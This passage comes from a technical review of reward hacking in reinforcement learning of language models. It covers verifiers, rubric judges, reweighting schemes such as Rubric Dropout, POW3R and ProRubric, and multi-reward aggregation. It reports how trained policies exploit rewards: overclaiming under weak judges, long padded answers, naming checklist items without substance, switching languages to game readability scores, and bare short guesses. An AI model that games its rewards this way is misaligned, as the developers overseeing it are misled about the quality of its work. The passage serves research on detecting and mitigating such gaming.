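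Max-min can do better when the designer knows which features might matter. In a simulated pandemic, the proxy included infections and the severity and smoothness of lockdowns but omitted political cost. ORPO lowered the true score from −12.0 to −12.8, while max-min raised it to −11.0. A version of max-min that considered only weighted sums of the proxy's features reached −9.9, even though those features did not include political cost.

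### One wrong answer accepted on many tasks

A single evaluator can also repeat the same error across tasks. A verifier, a program that accepts or rejects answers, might accept a different wrong answer to each question or the same wrong answer to all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) compares these cases while keeping the number of errors fixed.

They trained a very small language model, with about 100,000 parameters, to multiply single digits. There were 64 questions and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each question, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. At one extreme, each question had its own wrong answer, and at the other, all 64 shared one.

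In theory, the number of questions that share the wrong answer should make no difference. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a question by the same factor, so the wrong answer's share of the accepted answers stays the same. But actual training adjusts one set of parameters for all the questions, so what the model learns from one question affects its answers to others.

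Suppose the model gives the wrong answer 37 the same probability on every question, and that all the questions influence one another equally. Methods such as GRPO compare each reward with the average, which here is the pass rate V, the share of answers that the verifier accepts. Where the verifier accepts 37, the answer earns 1 − V more than average. Where the verifier rejects it, the answer earns V less. If the verifier accepts 37 on a fraction u of the questions, the net push is

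u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

Sharing therefore makes the wrong answer more common when u is above the pass rate V and less common when u is below it. V rises towards 1 as the model improves, so a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on 75% of the questions may become more common at first and then less common. If the verifier accepts it on every question, no question makes it less common.

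When a model gives a wrong answer more often on some questions than on others, as it usually does, u must be the share of the answer's probability that falls on questions where the verifier accepts it, with more weight on questions that influence the others more. In one condition, the verifier accepted a wrong answer on a quarter of the questions, but those questions held 68% of its probability before weighting. Few of the questions where the verifier rejected the answer could then lower its probability. The rule describes only part of the influence between questions, and Li and colleagues found that the rest was about as large. The rule gave the right direction for 70% of the individual questions they checked.

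Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted ones. The table shows how this share changed, in percentage points.

| Training | A different wrong answer for each question | One wrong answer for all |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, step size 0.001 | −10 | +3 |
| Exact calculation, step size 0.003 | −10 | +60 |
| Exact calculation, step size 0.01 | +21 | +87 |
| GRPO, step size 0.001 | −10 | +62 |

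The shared wrong answer did better in every row, but whether either kind became more common depended on the step size. The small rise in the first row is uncertain, because the wrong answer's final share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs.

Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network to check that shared parameters caused the difference. The number of questions with the same wrong answer then made little difference. Even when all 64 had it, that answer's share fell by 9 points and accuracy reached 96%.

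A KL penalty did not help when each question had a different wrong answer. A strong penalty kept the share of wrong answers at its starting level, so training could not suppress them, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways to repair a verifier that accepted both a wrong answer shared by all 64 questions and 64 separate wrong answers. One repair removed the shared answer from every question, and the other removed the separate ones. Both removed the same number of errors, but removing the shared answer left the model more accurate than removing the separate ones, by 8 points at the smaller step size and 38 points at the larger one. Most of the 8-point gap also appeared when the questions shared no parameters, so only the larger gap is strong evidence about sharing. In both cases, the verifier accepted at least 97% of the final answers, so a developer watching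 the reward would not have noticed a problem.

With the number of errors fixed, concentrating them in one answer made the final exploitation worse. The experiment does not compare when true accuracy starts to fall. Its shared error is also a single two-digit answer that the researchers had taught the model beforehand, whereas a real reward model's preference for lists is a looser pattern. Li and colleagues have not tested their explanation on large language models.

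*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines cases where language-model judges wrongly reject correct answers and the errors are shared across judges and tasks. Wrong rejections that follow a pattern spread to new cases during training. A model can learn to refuse questions it can answer because its judge rejected correct answers of that kind. Replacing the judge with a jury does not help if the jurors make the same error.

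## Checklist rewards with criteria dropped or reweighted

A rubric gives a developer more control over which features the reward counts than a verifier that gives one verdict per answer. A rubric is a checklist for a single prompt. For a medical question, it might list the points that a good answer should contain. A language model judges each point separately, so researchers can drop some criteria or change their weights while keeping the prompts, the judge and the training method the same. Experiments on rubrics therefore come closest to directly testing how concentrating optimization on a few features affects proxy exploitation.

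### How a rubric becomes a reward

The judge gives each criterion a verdict s of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With weights w and K criteria,

reward = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

An answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 3 points but misses one worth 2 gets a reward of 0.8. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats checking an answer against a known correct one as the special case with one criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking in this setting as overfitting to a brittle rubric.

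As in the two-feature model, optimization acts on a criterion only if answers to the same prompt differ on it. If the criteria are independent and a fraction p of the answers pass a criterion with weight w, that criterion contributes w²p(1 − p) to the variance of the score.

Rubric criteria are often not independent. If four criteria of weight 1 require the same thing in different words, an answer tends to pass all of them or none. If each has pass probability p, together they contribute about 16p(1 − p) to the variance of the reward, compared with 4p(1 − p) for four independent criteria. A long rubric can therefore still put most of the optimization pressure on one behaviour.

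### How policies exploit a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions. They compared two training judges with a panel of three stronger models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

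Every 25 steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge had rejected at the previous check but now accepted. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credit was undeserved. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine rose about as much under the weak judge.

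Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.316 by step 450.

This turn was not visible in the weak judge's scores, which kept rising almost to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to produce the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

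The team also sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unstated. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered a related idea or the general topic but did not make the required claim. These shares barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes.

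If training had gradually concentrated on one kind of mistake, that kind's share should have grown. The shares stayed stable, but this is only weak evidence against concentration, because a single behavior can cause all three kinds of mistake. For example, a policy that mentions many topics without explaining any of them could meet half of one criterion, imply another and come close to a third.

Using a better judge did not solve a separate problem, which is that answers can improve by the rubric's criteria and still get worse overall. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three judges compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell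 from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the content of the rubrics is responsible. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% among those that reward content and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% among those that penalize it. A rubric with dozens of criteria can be a narrow proxy because nearly all of them reward adding material. Conciseness is then an omitted attribute, like those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

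### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested whether a policy exploits a rubric less when the criteria that count keep changing. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, sampling 16 answers per prompt. The training rubrics averaged about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science.

GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, supplied the gold scores. Every 20 steps, both judges graded answers to 1,000 medical prompts from the hard part of HealthBench and 368 science prompts from the ResearchQA benchmark. None of these prompts were in the training data.

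In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Gao and colleagues had found the same curve for learned reward models. The gold score fell much more steeply in science, dropping more than 21 points by step 600.

Rubric Dropout removes a random fraction f of the criteria at each step, always leaving at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, since otherwise one answer could score higher than another just because its criteria were easier.

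Let δ be the difference between an answer's verdict on a criterion and the group's average verdict. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is the sum of w × δ over all criteria. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, then over many draws

average advantage = (1 − f) × sum of (w × δ)

variance of the advantage = f × (1 − f) × sum of (w² × δ²)

Dropping criteria shrinks the average advantage but doesn't change its sign, and the advantage varies more when it is concentrated in a few criteria. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 4. One gets it from a single criterion with weight 8, and the other from eight criteria with weight 1, with δ equal to 0.5 throughout. At f = 0.5, both advantages average 2, but the first is either 0 or 4, a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of only 0.7. Yang and colleagues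 suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvement.

Dropout also makes the criteria's influence on the policy more even, because of the division by the standard deviation. Suppose a rubric has two independent criteria with weights 2 and 1, and half the answers pass each. When both count, the first has twice as much influence as the second. If dropout removes one of them at random at each step, the other is the whole reward, and the division cancels its weight. Over many steps, the two criteria then have equal influence. With thirty criteria, the effect is in the same direction but much weaker.

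The table shows gold scores in percent, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject and policy size | Peak, no dropout | Peak, 50% dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
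| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout made little difference to the peak gold score, and it usually reduced the later decline but did not prevent it. In the largest science model, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak to step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Dropout also hardly changed the reward on training prompts, which suggests that it had not simply slowed learning.

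Runs can also be compared at the same level of overclaiming, which is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. When overclaiming reached 40% in the large medical model, the gold score was 28.5% without dropout and 31.3% with it. Dropout's advantage also persisted when the team extended training to two passes through the data.

The gains were largest on criteria that require an answer to fit the question. At step 600, the large medical model with 50% dropout satisfied 44.0% of the criteria on awareness of the patient's context, compared with 31.3% without dropout. The two scored almost equally on communication. Late in training without dropout, answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

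Removing too many criteria lowered the gold score. In medicine, the large model's late gold score was at or above the 28.2% baseline for every dropout fraction from 20% to 50%, but fell to 27.7% at 60%. Yang and colleagues think the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Dropout concentrates each update on fewer criteria and spreads the pressure across all of them only over many steps. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of switching between attributes, except that dropout chooses criteria at random, regardless of which currently matter most.

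### Dropping similar criteria together

Random dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same behaviour. For example, one of the medical rubrics is about nursemaid's elbow, and four of its sixteen criteria cover the anatomy that makes small children prone to this injury. One of the four requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A paragraph on anatomy could earn credit under any of the four.

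If r criteria reward the same behaviour and each drops out independently with probability f, all of them drop out together with probability f^r. With four criteria and f = 0.5, that happens on only 6% of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. The reward for the behaviour then disappears on about half of all steps.

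At the same dropout fraction, Block Dropout gave a late gold score 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout did, across both subjects and all three model sizes. Overclaiming was also lower in every case. This supports counting features by the behaviour they reward.

However, the largest of these gains shows how much the results can vary by chance. The team ran each kind of dropout twice on the 4-billion-parameter medical model. Independent dropout scored 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second, while Block Dropout scored 25.1% and then 25.9%. The reported gain of 2.8 points compares the second runs. In the first runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than independent dropout.

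The two runs of independent dropout differ by 3.1 points, which is more than most of the medical differences in the table, and the second run was no better than training without dropout. Every other setting had a single run, so the consistency across settings is better evidence than any single number. Dropout beat the baseline in eleven of the table's twelve comparisons and tied in the other, and the gains in science were mostly larger than the 3.1-point gap between runs.

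### Shifting weight to criteria that separate answers

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, take almost the opposite approach. Their method, POW3R, increases the weight of criteria on which the sampled answers differ. They sampled answers to 1,300 prompts from two untrained policies and found that, for about half of the criteria, either every answer passed or every answer failed. These criteria still held 45% to 51% of the weight within their categories, such as truthfulness or style. The weight people had given a criterion was almost unrelated to how much the answers differed on it.

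POW3R multiplies each human-assigned weight by

factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × (standard deviation of the verdicts / average standard deviation in the category)

The factor stays between 0.67 and 1.5. It changes gradually from one pass through the data to the next, and POW3R then rescales the weights so that every category keeps its total weight.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying the weights of all the useful criteria by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged. Moving weight away from criteria that score all of a group's responses the same therefore matters only when it changes the useful criteria's weights relative to each other, which weakens the argument about wasted weight. Such a change can happen between categories, because a useful criterion gains more weight if most of the others in its category are useless.

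It can also happen within a category. POW3R gives more weight to the criteria that vary most, and these already receive most of the optimization pressure. Suppose a category has two uncorrelated criteria with equal weights. Eight of the 16 answers pass the first, and only one passes the second. Before reweighting, the first contributes 81% of the category's variance. POW3R multiplies the weights by 1.17 and 0.83, which raises that share to 90%.

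POW3R works well when measured on the rubrics themselves. Tyagi and colleagues trained three policies on questions about images and three on HealthBench, averaging three runs for each setting. POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons with other ways of combining the verdicts. For a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench, the score rose from 28.0% to 29.6% with fixed weights and to 32.7% with POW3R. Training was also faster, with one policy reaching a validation score of 46% on the image questions by step 83, compared with step 249 for fixed weights.

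These tests were not designed to detect exploitation. GPT-5.4-nano judged answers in training and the closely related GPT-5.4-mini judged them in the final evaluation, so the gains could partly reflect errors that both judges share. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias in the judge would also affect which criteria POW3R gives more weight.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, confirmed the in-domain gain with a different policy and judge, though with one run per condition. POW3R satisfied 0.9 percentage points more criteria than ordinary GRPO, averaged over four datasets. Their own method gained 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO, but only matched it on two other policies.

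That method treats a rubric like an exam. Each answer has an unknown quality z, and each criterion has a difficulty b and a sharpness a. The chance of passing is Φ(a × (z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A network predicts a and b from the wording of the criterion, and the reward is the most probable z given all the pass/fail verdicts. If answers of similar quality pass a criterion only 10% of the time, passing it moves the estimate nine times as much as failing it. A verdict's weight therefore depends on the answer's other verdicts, whereas POW3R gives each criterion one weight for the whole group.

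Yazdani and colleagues also tested the effect of random judge errors on 30% of the criteria. They measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those from error-free verdicts, with 100% meaning an identical direction. At a medium error level in medicine, the match was 48% for fixed weights, 44% for POW3R and 56% for a version of their own method. POW3R did worse than fixed weights on all four datasets at all three error levels. Random errors make verdicts on a criterion vary more, so a method that gives more weight to criteria with varied verdicts can favor those the judge grades least reliably.

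Their method handled errors on particular criteria well, but not errors that favour long answers. When the judge was lenient towards longer answers, the method did slightly worse than a simple count of satisfied criteria in all 19 settings tested.

Later proposals try to keep the training signal useful without simply favouring the criteria that vary most. *RuACT* (2026) splits a criterion that every answer passes into finer ones that can distinguish the answers again, without increasing the total weight. *MetaRubric* (2026) shifts weight towards groups of criteria that the policy often fails, but limits the credit for each to what the answer states and supports.

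### Dropout and reweighting compared

Yang and colleagues also trained their 8-billion-parameter medical model with POW3R. The values in the table are percentages, averaged over steps 400 to 600 except in the peak column.

| Method | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Late training-judge score | Overclaimed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 31.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 | 40.4 |
| 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 68.5 | 37.2 |
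| POW3R | 31.0 | 27.0 | 67.2 | 42.2 |

POW3R had the lowest late gold score and the most overclaiming of all the medical runs at this size, including those with other dropout fractions. Yang and colleagues conclude that a policy generalizes better to new prompts when optimization pressure is spread across criteria. They suggest that POW3R may direct pressure to the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

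The gold score peaks at almost the same level in all three runs, which differ mainly in how far it falls afterwards. Its late average is 4.0 points below the peak with POW3R, 3.0 with fixed weights and 1.4 with dropout. The comparison therefore supports "faster" in the sense that the gold score declines more steeply after the peak, but gives no evidence that exploitation starts earlier.

Even this support is weak. POW3R trails fixed weights by 1.2 points in a single run, while two runs of the same dropout setting on the smaller medical model differed by 3.1 points. The training judge also scored POW3R 1.3 points lower than fixed weights, so the gap between the two judges did not widen. Much of the deficit could therefore come from answers that are worse by both judges' standards rather than from extra exploitation. The clearest sign of exploitation is the 1.8-point rise in overclaiming.

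The gold judge is a single model that grades with a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found longer, less accurate answers, which could score well with such a judge. The gold scores may therefore understate the damage under all three methods.

The version of POW3R in this comparison also lacks two restraints that Tyagi and colleagues built into the original. The training rubrics had no categories, so weight could move across the whole rubric, and the factors changed at every step instead of gradually.

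POW3R also changes more than concentration. Its weights depend on the judge's verdicts on just 16 answers, so they fluctuate and can follow the judge's errors. If POW3R also speeds up training, as Tyagi and colleagues found, its policy may be further along the same rise and decline by step 400. Yang and colleagues compared the methods after the same number of steps rather than at the same KL, so a method that learns faster would look worse after the peak even if it did no more harm per nat of KL.

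## Adding up several rewards when some are easier to earn

Rubric Dropout and POW3R change which criteria count and by how much, but both still add up the verdicts. An answer can therefore make up for a missed criterion by meeting others with the same total weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines whether this can lead a long rubric to reward mostly its easiest items.

### Easy criteria that offset hard ones

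The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical rubrics, most of which had 20 to 30 criteria. In such a rubric, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care. The model can easily add the reminder, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that it can't do reliably. Maximizing expected reward does not favor the harder criterion over the easier one.

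The results were scored in two ways, both on HealthBench with a separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the judge. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

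Mahmoud and colleagues had found a similar reversal and attributed it to what rubrics leave out. The researchers looked for other causes by changing one part of the training at a time.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
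| Sum, with a KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, with a KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Shortening the answers by 42% hardly changed their appropriateness, so length alone does not explain why appropriateness fell. The smaller KL penalty removed most of the gain in coverage without restoring appropriateness. The larger penalty restored appropriateness, mainly by keeping the model close to where it started.

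The choice of judge does not explain the fall either. GPT-5.6-luna, a model from another developer, gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness and the trained one 14.4. Both judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94% of the pairs where it had one.

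The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points, whereas just rewording the answer added 1.1. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, so an answer could lose its main advice, name a checklist item and still score higher than before. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward.

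### Rewarding complete groups

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort the items in each checklist into two to five groups. For a medical question, these might cover ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

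Let q be 1 if an answer satisfies a criterion and 0 if it does not. For a group of m criteria,

group verdict = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_m

reward = sum of (group weight × group verdict) / sum of group weights

Suppose the policy satisfies each criterion independently, with probability p. A small increase in one criterion's p then raises the expected reward at the rate

rate = group's share of the total weight × product of the other criteria's p

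For example, each of ten equally weighted criteria has a rate of 0.1 in a plain sum. Suppose they are instead split into two groups of five, and in one group the policy satisfies each of four easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. The hard criterion's rate is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.33, and each easy one's is 0.5 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.04. Within any group, a criterion's rate is inversely proportional to how often the policy satisfies it, so the one satisfied least often has the highest rate.

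ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness to 34.9, recovering about a third of the drop from the untrained model's score. Grouping also removed the gain from naming an item in the editing test.

All-or-nothing groups are not essential. Partial credit for each group gave 36.3, and a single overall score from a judge that read the whole checklist gave 36.7. In all of these versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

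The choice of criteria also matters. The researchers kept the plain sum but added one heavily weighted criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. This criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was likely.

Even with ProRubric, the trained model scored well below the untrained model's 54.1 on appropriateness. The reward is still a sum across groups, so extra material can earn points, and the answers were more than three times as long as before training. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric-trained model's answers, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's.

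The training was repeated with a check every 50 steps. With the plain sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and ended at 23.8. With ProRubric, it was 50.3 at step 50 and ended at 35.3. ProRubric's grouping made the decline slower and smaller, but the checks were too far apart to show whether the decline also began later.

The effect of training on the plain sum also varied by subject. On a common set of four criteria, it lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Responses earned no detectable reward for naming checklist items in science or writing. Writing rubrics did reward unrequested material, though, and the researchers have no firm explanation for why appropriateness improved in writing.

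### The reward that varies most

Rubric verdicts are all 0 or 1, but developers also add up separate reward functions whose scores can vary by very different amounts. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that GRPO favours the reward with the highest variance.

Suppose two uncorrelated rewards, R₁ and R₂, have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ among the answers to a prompt. Their sum has standard deviation s = √(s₁² + s₂²), and GRPO divides by s to get the advantage. The covariance of R₁ with the advantage is therefore s₁²/s. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by s₁ gives a correlation of s₁/s. For R₂, the correlation is s₂/s. Squaring these correlations gives each reward's share of the total variance, and these shares determine how the KL budget is divided in the two-feature model.

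Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. On literary passages, a small Llama model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.065 for accuracy and 0.204 for readability. If the two were uncorrelated, their sum would have a standard deviation of 0.214, and readability would supply 91% of the sum's variance. The advantage would then have a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy and 0.95 with readability.

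A translation one standard deviation above average in accuracy and one below in readability would have an advantage of (0.065 − 0.204)/0.214 = −0.65, so training would make it less likely. These figures are only a guide, because they describe variation across passages, whereas GRPO compares translations of the same passage.

If the rewards have a correlation of c, the correlation between R₁ and the advantage becomes (s₁ + c × s₂)/s. With the same standard deviations, this is negative when c is below −0.32. GRPO would then tend to reduce accuracy from the start, even though accuracy is one of the two rewards.

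MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. With two rewards, each then has the same correlation with the advantage, √((1 + c)/2), where c is the correlation between the two rewards. This value is positive unless c = −1.

With ordinary GRPO, the Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to answer in English, which the readability formula scored highly. GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the starting model's 36% of the time. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations 69% of the time.

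Translation into Chinese went wrong in the same way. The share of outputs in other languages rose from 15% to 69% with GRPO and fell to 6% with MO-GRPO. Fixing the faulty reward worked almost as well as rebalancing the two rewards. When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for outputs that were not in Chinese, GRPO's share of such outputs fell to 1% and its win rate rose from 33% to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

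In a simpler test, a policy chose repeatedly among 50 options, each with three rewards whose random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. All three rewards ranked the options in the same order on average, so the problem was noise hiding a clear signal. A reward can therefore dominate because it is noisy, not only because it is easy to raise.

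The last experiment combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Llama model's reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but it also means training achieved very little.

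Giving rewards equal variance gives them equal influence, which Ichihara and colleagues note may be wrong if safety matters more than style, or if one reward model is less reliable than another. If a designer multiplied a safety reward by ten to give it priority, MO-GRPO would cancel the change. Ichihara and colleagues suggest applying explicit weights after the division.

### Shortcuts that crowd out correct answers

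Two papers from late 2026 study how combining rewards can cause harm even if each reward is valid. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this problem aggregation-induced reward hacking. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, they trained models on mathematics with rewards for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. In their main comparison, they varied only how they weighted the rewards.

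With equal weights, a wrong answer that is short and correctly formatted scores 2, while a correct answer that runs out of space before finishing the required format can score only 1. The policy can then learn the easier format and length rewards first and produce too few correct solutions to recover, which Yuan and colleagues call "shortcut lock-in."

Suppose a group has seven shortcut answers scoring 2 and one correct answer scoring 1. The mean is 1.875 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of −2.6 and becomes less likely. If all eight answers are shortcuts with the same score, every advantage is zero and the group gives GRPO no learning signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this general weakness in *COPO*.

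Between steps 35 and 40 of the experiment, the total reward jumped from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. By the end of training, a Qwen3-4B model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 55.9% to 37.5%.

Equal weights do not always have this effect. Accuracy ended at 54.3% with PPO instead of GRPO, and at 52.5% with GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately. A second model, DeepSeek-Math, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% even with GRPO and equal weights.

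As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues propose adjusting the weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that are lower than the others, fluctuate more or have stopped improving. The Qwen model's accuracy then rose to 60.7%, but its format compliance was 70%, compared with 94% under equal weights.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, pair a reward for correctness with one that is easier to earn. They model a policy that can follow an easy strategy, a correct strategy or a useless one. The easy strategy always earns the easy reward, and earns the correctness reward too with probability η. The correct strategy earns both with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the correctness reward alone with probability ρ. If each reward is worth one point and the designer adds them,

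lead of the easy strategy = (1 − η) × (1 − ρ)

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy strategy is ahead by 0.09 points. Li and colleagues prove that the average GRPO update eventually leads to the easy strategy from any starting point if η and ρ are both below 1. The result covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one.

The true objective also rises and then falls in this model. In one simulation, the policy started with the correct strategy at 45%, the easy one at 5% and the useless one at 50%. The correct strategy gained at first because it was better than the useless one, but the easy strategy had a small advantage over it and eventually overtook it.

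In the language-model experiments, Li and colleagues kept the starting model, data and training budget the same and changed only how they combined the rewards. In one setting, any answer under 200 tokens earned the easier reward. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved new mathematics problems within four attempts.

| Reward | Problems solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.6% | 497 |
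| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 |
| Only for answers both correct and short | 21.9% | 9 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 58.1% | 175 |

With the plain sum, the model gave a bare guess of about nine tokens. It still solved more problems than before training, but far fewer than when trained on correctness alone. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 48.1% when trained on correctness alone and 13.8% when trained on the sum, which was about the same as without training. In a programming task, Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% before training, 59.3% after training on correctness alone, and 35.0% after training with an added reward for fast code.

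MO-GRPO did not help because one reward is still easier to earn than the other when both have equal influence. GDPO, which normalizes rewards in a similar way, had worked much better for Yuan and colleagues, possibly because their model already solved most of its problems before training.

Reducing the weight of the easy reward is also unreliable. Suppose none of the eight answers in a group is correct and only one is short. If the reward for being short has weight w, that answer scores w and the others score zero. GRPO divides by a standard deviation proportional to w, so the short answer has an advantage of 2.6 whether w is 0.5 or 0.01. In another setting, Li and colleagues rewarded any negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of problems. With Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller weight delayed the shift to negative answers, but nearly all answers were eventually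 negative at every weight they tested. With Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 prevented this shift.

Their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct:

reward = correct × (1 + λ × short) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. The all-or-nothing rule instead rewards only answers that are both correct and short, so a correct long answer earns 0 and the model gets no credit for the reasoning that most problems need. That may be why the rule failed here even though all-or-nothing groups helped with medical rubrics.

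To choose which reward to protect, the method trains briefly on each reward alone and selects the one that changes the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. It selected correctness in every test, but Li and colleagues warn that a reward that causes little policy drift is not guaranteed to match the true objective.

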